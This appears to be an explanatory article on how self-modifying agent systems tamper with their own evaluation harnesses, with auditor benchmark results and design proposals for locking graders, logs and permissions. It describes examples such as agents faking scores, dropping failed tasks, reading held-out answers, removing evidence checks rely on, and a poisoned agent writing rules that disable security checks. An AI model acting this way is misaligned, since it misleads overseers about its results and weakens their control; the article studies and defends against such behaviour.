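| Obligation | What has to be true | Possible violation |
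|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | Counting any non-empty answer as correct |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | Saving an accuracy of 1.0 instead of the real figure |
| Procedural integrity | The code follows the agreed procedure | Repeating failed tasks when the rules allow one attempt |
| Authorization and access | The code stays within its permissions | Reading held-out answers |
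| Protected artifacts and state | Protected files keep their contents | Rewriting a reference test |
| Provenance | Each result belongs to the right version and run | Giving a new variant its parent's score |
| Completeness | Every required item is present | Leaving failed tasks out of the average |

Real harness changes come without verified labels, so the researchers built a test with known answers. They had GPT-5.6 Sol plant pairs of edits in recorded changes from HyperAgents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow (a system that searches for better agent workflows). Each pair had a harmful edit and a harmless one, in the same location and with the same apparent purpose.

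In the classification test, an auditor judged one marked passage at a time. In the search test, it had to find the tampering itself.

| Auditor | Passages classified correctly | Planted tampering found | Harmless edits flagged | Cost of search test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% | $93 |
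| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 7.4% | $69 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

Random guessing was correct 49.6% of the time. The trained Qwen model found most of the tampering only because it flagged almost everything. Auditors also had trouble explaining what was wrong. In the search test, no auditor named the right function for more than 53% of the planted tampering, or the right obligation for more than 61%.

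The researchers chose Luna, the cheapest of the accurate auditors, to examine the real runs. Besides AFlow and the two systems that rewrite themselves, they included ADAS, in which a fixed agent designs new agents, and ScientistOne, an automated research system that edits its workspace but does not evolve its own harness.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent |
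|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Ancestry not recorded |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The last column gives averages over several runs. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten iterations remained in the final agent, 80 to 100 iterations into the run. The systems also differed in where the findings occurred. Evaluation code accounted for 59% of findings in HyperAgents, execution for 42% in ADAS, and recording for 30% in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

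### How far to trust these rates

The headline rates are based on what Luna flagged, not on what a person confirmed. Wang, Zhang and Shao inspected a sample of its findings by hand, but they did not use a second auditor on the real runs. Luna may also have had an advantage in the test with planted edits, because a model from its own family wrote them.

The false-alarm rate of 6.3% applies to a single edit. A real harness change can contain many edits, and one false alarm is enough to count the whole iteration. Suppose a clean change has 20 places where Luna might raise a false alarm, each with a probability of 6.3% and independent of the others. The chance of at least one is:

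1 − 0.937^20 ≈ 0.73

That is almost the rate for HyperAgents. With only five such places, the rate would be 28%. The difference between HyperAgents and AFlow could therefore be partly due to the size of their changes.

This calculation probably overstates the problem, since the harmless edits in the test resembled tampering and ordinary edits often won't. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering. But without a false-alarm rate for whole iterations, nobody can tell how much of the 73.6% is real.

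The labels don't depend on the agent's intent or on whether the edit helped the variant. A variant that accidentally drops a log entry can produce a finding even if its score is correct. The 84.6% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of iterations in which ADAS tried to cheat.

Some of the flagged edits may also have been allowed. The evaluator in HyperAgents is outside the editable code, yet most findings there concern evaluation. Luna may have flagged faults in evaluation code that the agent wrote itself, such as its score tracker. Such faults could mislead the agent without affecting its official score. Another possible explanation is that the boundary was enforced less strictly than described. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the description itself is unclear. The ethics statement includes "evaluation harnesses" in what the system may modify, but the method description mentions only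 the agent's own code.

Results on held-out tasks are some evidence that the gains were not simply false scores. An agent can evidently be better than the one it started from even if an audit finds several problems with it. HyperAgents' best agents predicted whether research papers would be accepted with a median accuracy of 71% on test papers that the system could not see. The starting agent scored zero, but only because its answers were in the wrong format, so the fairer comparison is with an existing human-designed reviewer, which scored 63%. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never trained on, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent.

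### The minimum that must stay outside

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, the November 2026 survey, lists three things that a self-modifying harness must never control: the code that grades it, its audit logs and its own permissions. All three need a write lock for ordinary agents too.

The survey adds the rule that a modified harness may never give itself broader access to files, the network or other programs than its parent had. Without this rule, each version could expand its access slightly, and no single step would look alarming.

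With only this minimum locked, the agent can still rewrite much of its harness, including how it manages its context, when it stops, which tools it has and how it checks its work before submitting it. The survey counts these self-checks as editable because they do not decide the agent's score.

A small experiment in the survey suggests that an agent can still make large gains within these limits. The experiment started with a simple harness for Gemini 3.8 Flash and kept the final grading outside it. One method rewrote one module at a time and accepted a change only if it passed a validation test and stayed within a token budget. Another rewrote the whole harness without these conditions.

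| Harness | Held-out tasks solved | Tokens per task | Tasks solved with a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 of 40 | 114,800 | 4 of 40 |
| One module at a time, with checks | 16 of 40 | 46,700 | 15 of 40 |
| Whole harness, no checks | 17 of 40 | 451,600 | 12 of 40 |

The unchecked version raised its own limit from 12 turns to 28, which helps explain its cost. The checked version also proposed a higher limit, but the harness rejected it because validation accuracy fell and token use exceeded the budget. With 40 tasks, the rise from 2 is far too large to be luck, though the difference between 16 and 17 is not meaningful. But the original harness was deliberately basic, so a well-designed one would have less room to improve.

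Locking the three parts on the list is not enough for every system. Variant 114 left the checking functions alone and removed the evidence they needed. Designers should also lock the held-out tasks and the rule that decides which variants survive, because an agent that controls that rule can keep a poor variant even when the variant is scored accurately.

### Why every change needs a check

In a self-improving system, an edited harness produces the next generation, which inherits the edit. A false score also affects which agents have offspring. HyperAgents gives each agent in the archive a weight, and its chance of becoming a parent is its share of the total:

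weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − midpoint))) × 1 ÷ (1 + number of children)

The midpoint is the average of the three best scores. Suppose an archive holds eleven agents without children, all with a true score of 0.30. Each has a 9% chance of becoming the next parent. If one agent could report a false score of 1.00, the midpoint would rise to 0.53 and that agent's chance to 53%. Its children would inherit the code that does this and report 1.00 too. HyperAgents' fixed evaluator is meant to prevent this, but a system with an editable scorer lacks that protection.

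A check at the end of the run is weaker. Comparing the last two versions misses an edit made 90 rounds earlier, because both contain it, and comparing the last version with the first requires finding a few lines among all the changes made since then. Like late re-scoring, even a perfect late check can't recover the honest variants that the search neglected.

Checking each change as it arrives takes comparatively few resources. Luna's entire search test cost about $8, while one Darwin Gödel Machine run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks. When tampering is rare, many flags could be false alarms, so the harness should not delete a flagged variant automatically. It can keep the variant out of the archive until a clean copy of the scorer has tested it and someone has read the edit.

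An agent's memory can also carry a problem into later tasks. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* cites an experiment in which a few poisoned training tasks led a self-modifying agent to write permanent rules that disabled security checks. The agent then followed those rules on clean tasks. The survey therefore recommends recording where each saved rule came from. It also recommends retesting archived agents when the permission rules change, because an old score may favour a variant that the new rules would reject.

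### When a fixed evaluator becomes outdated

The argument against a permanently fixed evaluator is that it stops being useful as the agent improves. Once an agent solves nearly every task in a fixed set, the score can no longer show whether a new variant is better. The search may then favour variants that exploit peculiarities of those tasks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed tasks and evaluation limit how far HyperAgents can improve.

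*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) offers some evidence from agents that write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check each step. One search for better agents used the same 76 problems throughout, while another made its problems harder as the agents improved but left the Lean checker unchanged. On held-out problems, the best agent from the second search solved 45.1%, compared with 32.0% and 26.6% for the top two agents from the first. The 45.1% is probably a little too high because the researchers used the held-out results to choose that agent.

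Designers can update the tasks without giving the agent control over them. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) uses games because a program can generate new ones at a chosen difficulty. The benchmark creates the held-out games first and excludes duplicates of them from the training set. It classifies a gain as self-improvement if it persists on games the agent never saw while improving, and as task fitting if it does not.

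Some work has no exact checker, and there the judge itself may need to improve. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, develops agents and their judges together. It divides the search into periods:

1. During a period, one frozen judge grades every agent.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops rival judges and compares their verdicts with a fixed set of human or objective verdicts, called the anchor.
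3. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the current judge only if it does better on the anchor. A tie keeps the current judge.
4. The system erases every score that depended on the old judge, and scores old work again when it needs to.

The system compares judges by a cautious estimate of their accuracy, so a new judge can't win through a short lucky streak. The estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures. A judge that is right on 80 of 100 cases gets about 0.73, while one that is right on 9 of 10 gets only 0.64.

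On DeepSWE, a software benchmark, the Red Queen search used a code reviewer as its changing judge, alongside the benchmark's own tests. Its best agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator. The difference was smaller on Polyglot, 71.7% against 69.9%.

The system can also correct a judge that is too lenient. When a new judge of research papers replaced an old one, the system collected the AI-written papers the old judge had accepted and rewarded later judges for rejecting them. This eventually produced a judge that was equally strict with human and AI work.

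The judge is not fully independent, because the same program rewrites both the judge and the agents. In the DeepSWE run, 83% of accepted changes affected code that the coder and the reviewer shared. One change could therefore cause the coder to introduce a fault and the reviewer to miss it. The anchor protects against this only if it contains such faults, and years of selection against the same anchor could make it less reliable, as with any fixed test.

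Even so, the system keeps the anchor, the replacement rule and the scoring code fixed, so an agent cannot rewrite its evaluation freely. *VeriEvolve* (2026) finds the same pattern in other recent systems whose evaluators change. Each still relies on an external benchmark, a formal checker, a set of known answers or human judgment. The case against a permanent evaluator therefore supports replacing it between periods, with approval from someone or something outside the agent. As with any amendment, old and new scores are comparable only after re-scoring.

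A human team could do the same without an evolving judge. It could freeze the evaluator for 20 generations, write harder tasks without checking which variants they would favour, and then test the whole archive on them.

### Are the gains from harness evolution real?

An evolved harness can score higher only because the search gave the model more attempts at the same tasks. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared harness evolution with five independent attempts using the original harness. They ran both on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and averaged the results of three models.

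| Method | Solved when no tests were available | Solved when tests were available |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Best of five attempts, original harness | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Evolved harness | 67.4% | 69.7% |

With tests available, the five-attempt method could submit whichever attempt passed, a large advantage over a single attempt with the evolved harness. But harness evolution reached only 79.0% even when a task counted as solved if any of the five versions in the harness search solved it.

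The researchers then used 45 tasks to evolve the harness, 10 to choose a version and 34 to test it. On the test tasks, the average was 63.2% both before and after. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. A test with 34 tasks could easily miss a gain of a few points, but these results don't support a large one.

Results were better on long games with frequent feedback. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games, letting Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite its harness raised its average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with the same number of actions. The agent built tools for exploring each game, such as one that compared successive screens. It adapted its harness to one game at a time, so the gain is real for that game but does not show that the harness would help on another.

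In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the model that writes harness changes from the model that uses them. They scored each task before the system could learn from it, which makes their results less vulnerable to memorisation. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B, a mid-level model, gained the most, at 19.3 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 2.6, perhaps because it had less room to improve, and the weaker Qwen3-32B gained 4.4. Weak models often failed to load the new instructions or stopped following them partway through.

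Which model wrote the changes mattered much less. The best and worst models differed by at most 3.1 points on any of three benchmarks, and the smallest, with 9 billion parameters, did best on one of them. A designer may therefore lose little by choosing a model that rarely tampers instead of the most capable one.

Small gains are also easy to fake. If a harness solves 70 of 100 tasks and an edit drops four failed tasks from the total, the score rises 2.9 points to 72.9%, a larger gain than Opus 4.6 made on SWE-bench Verified.
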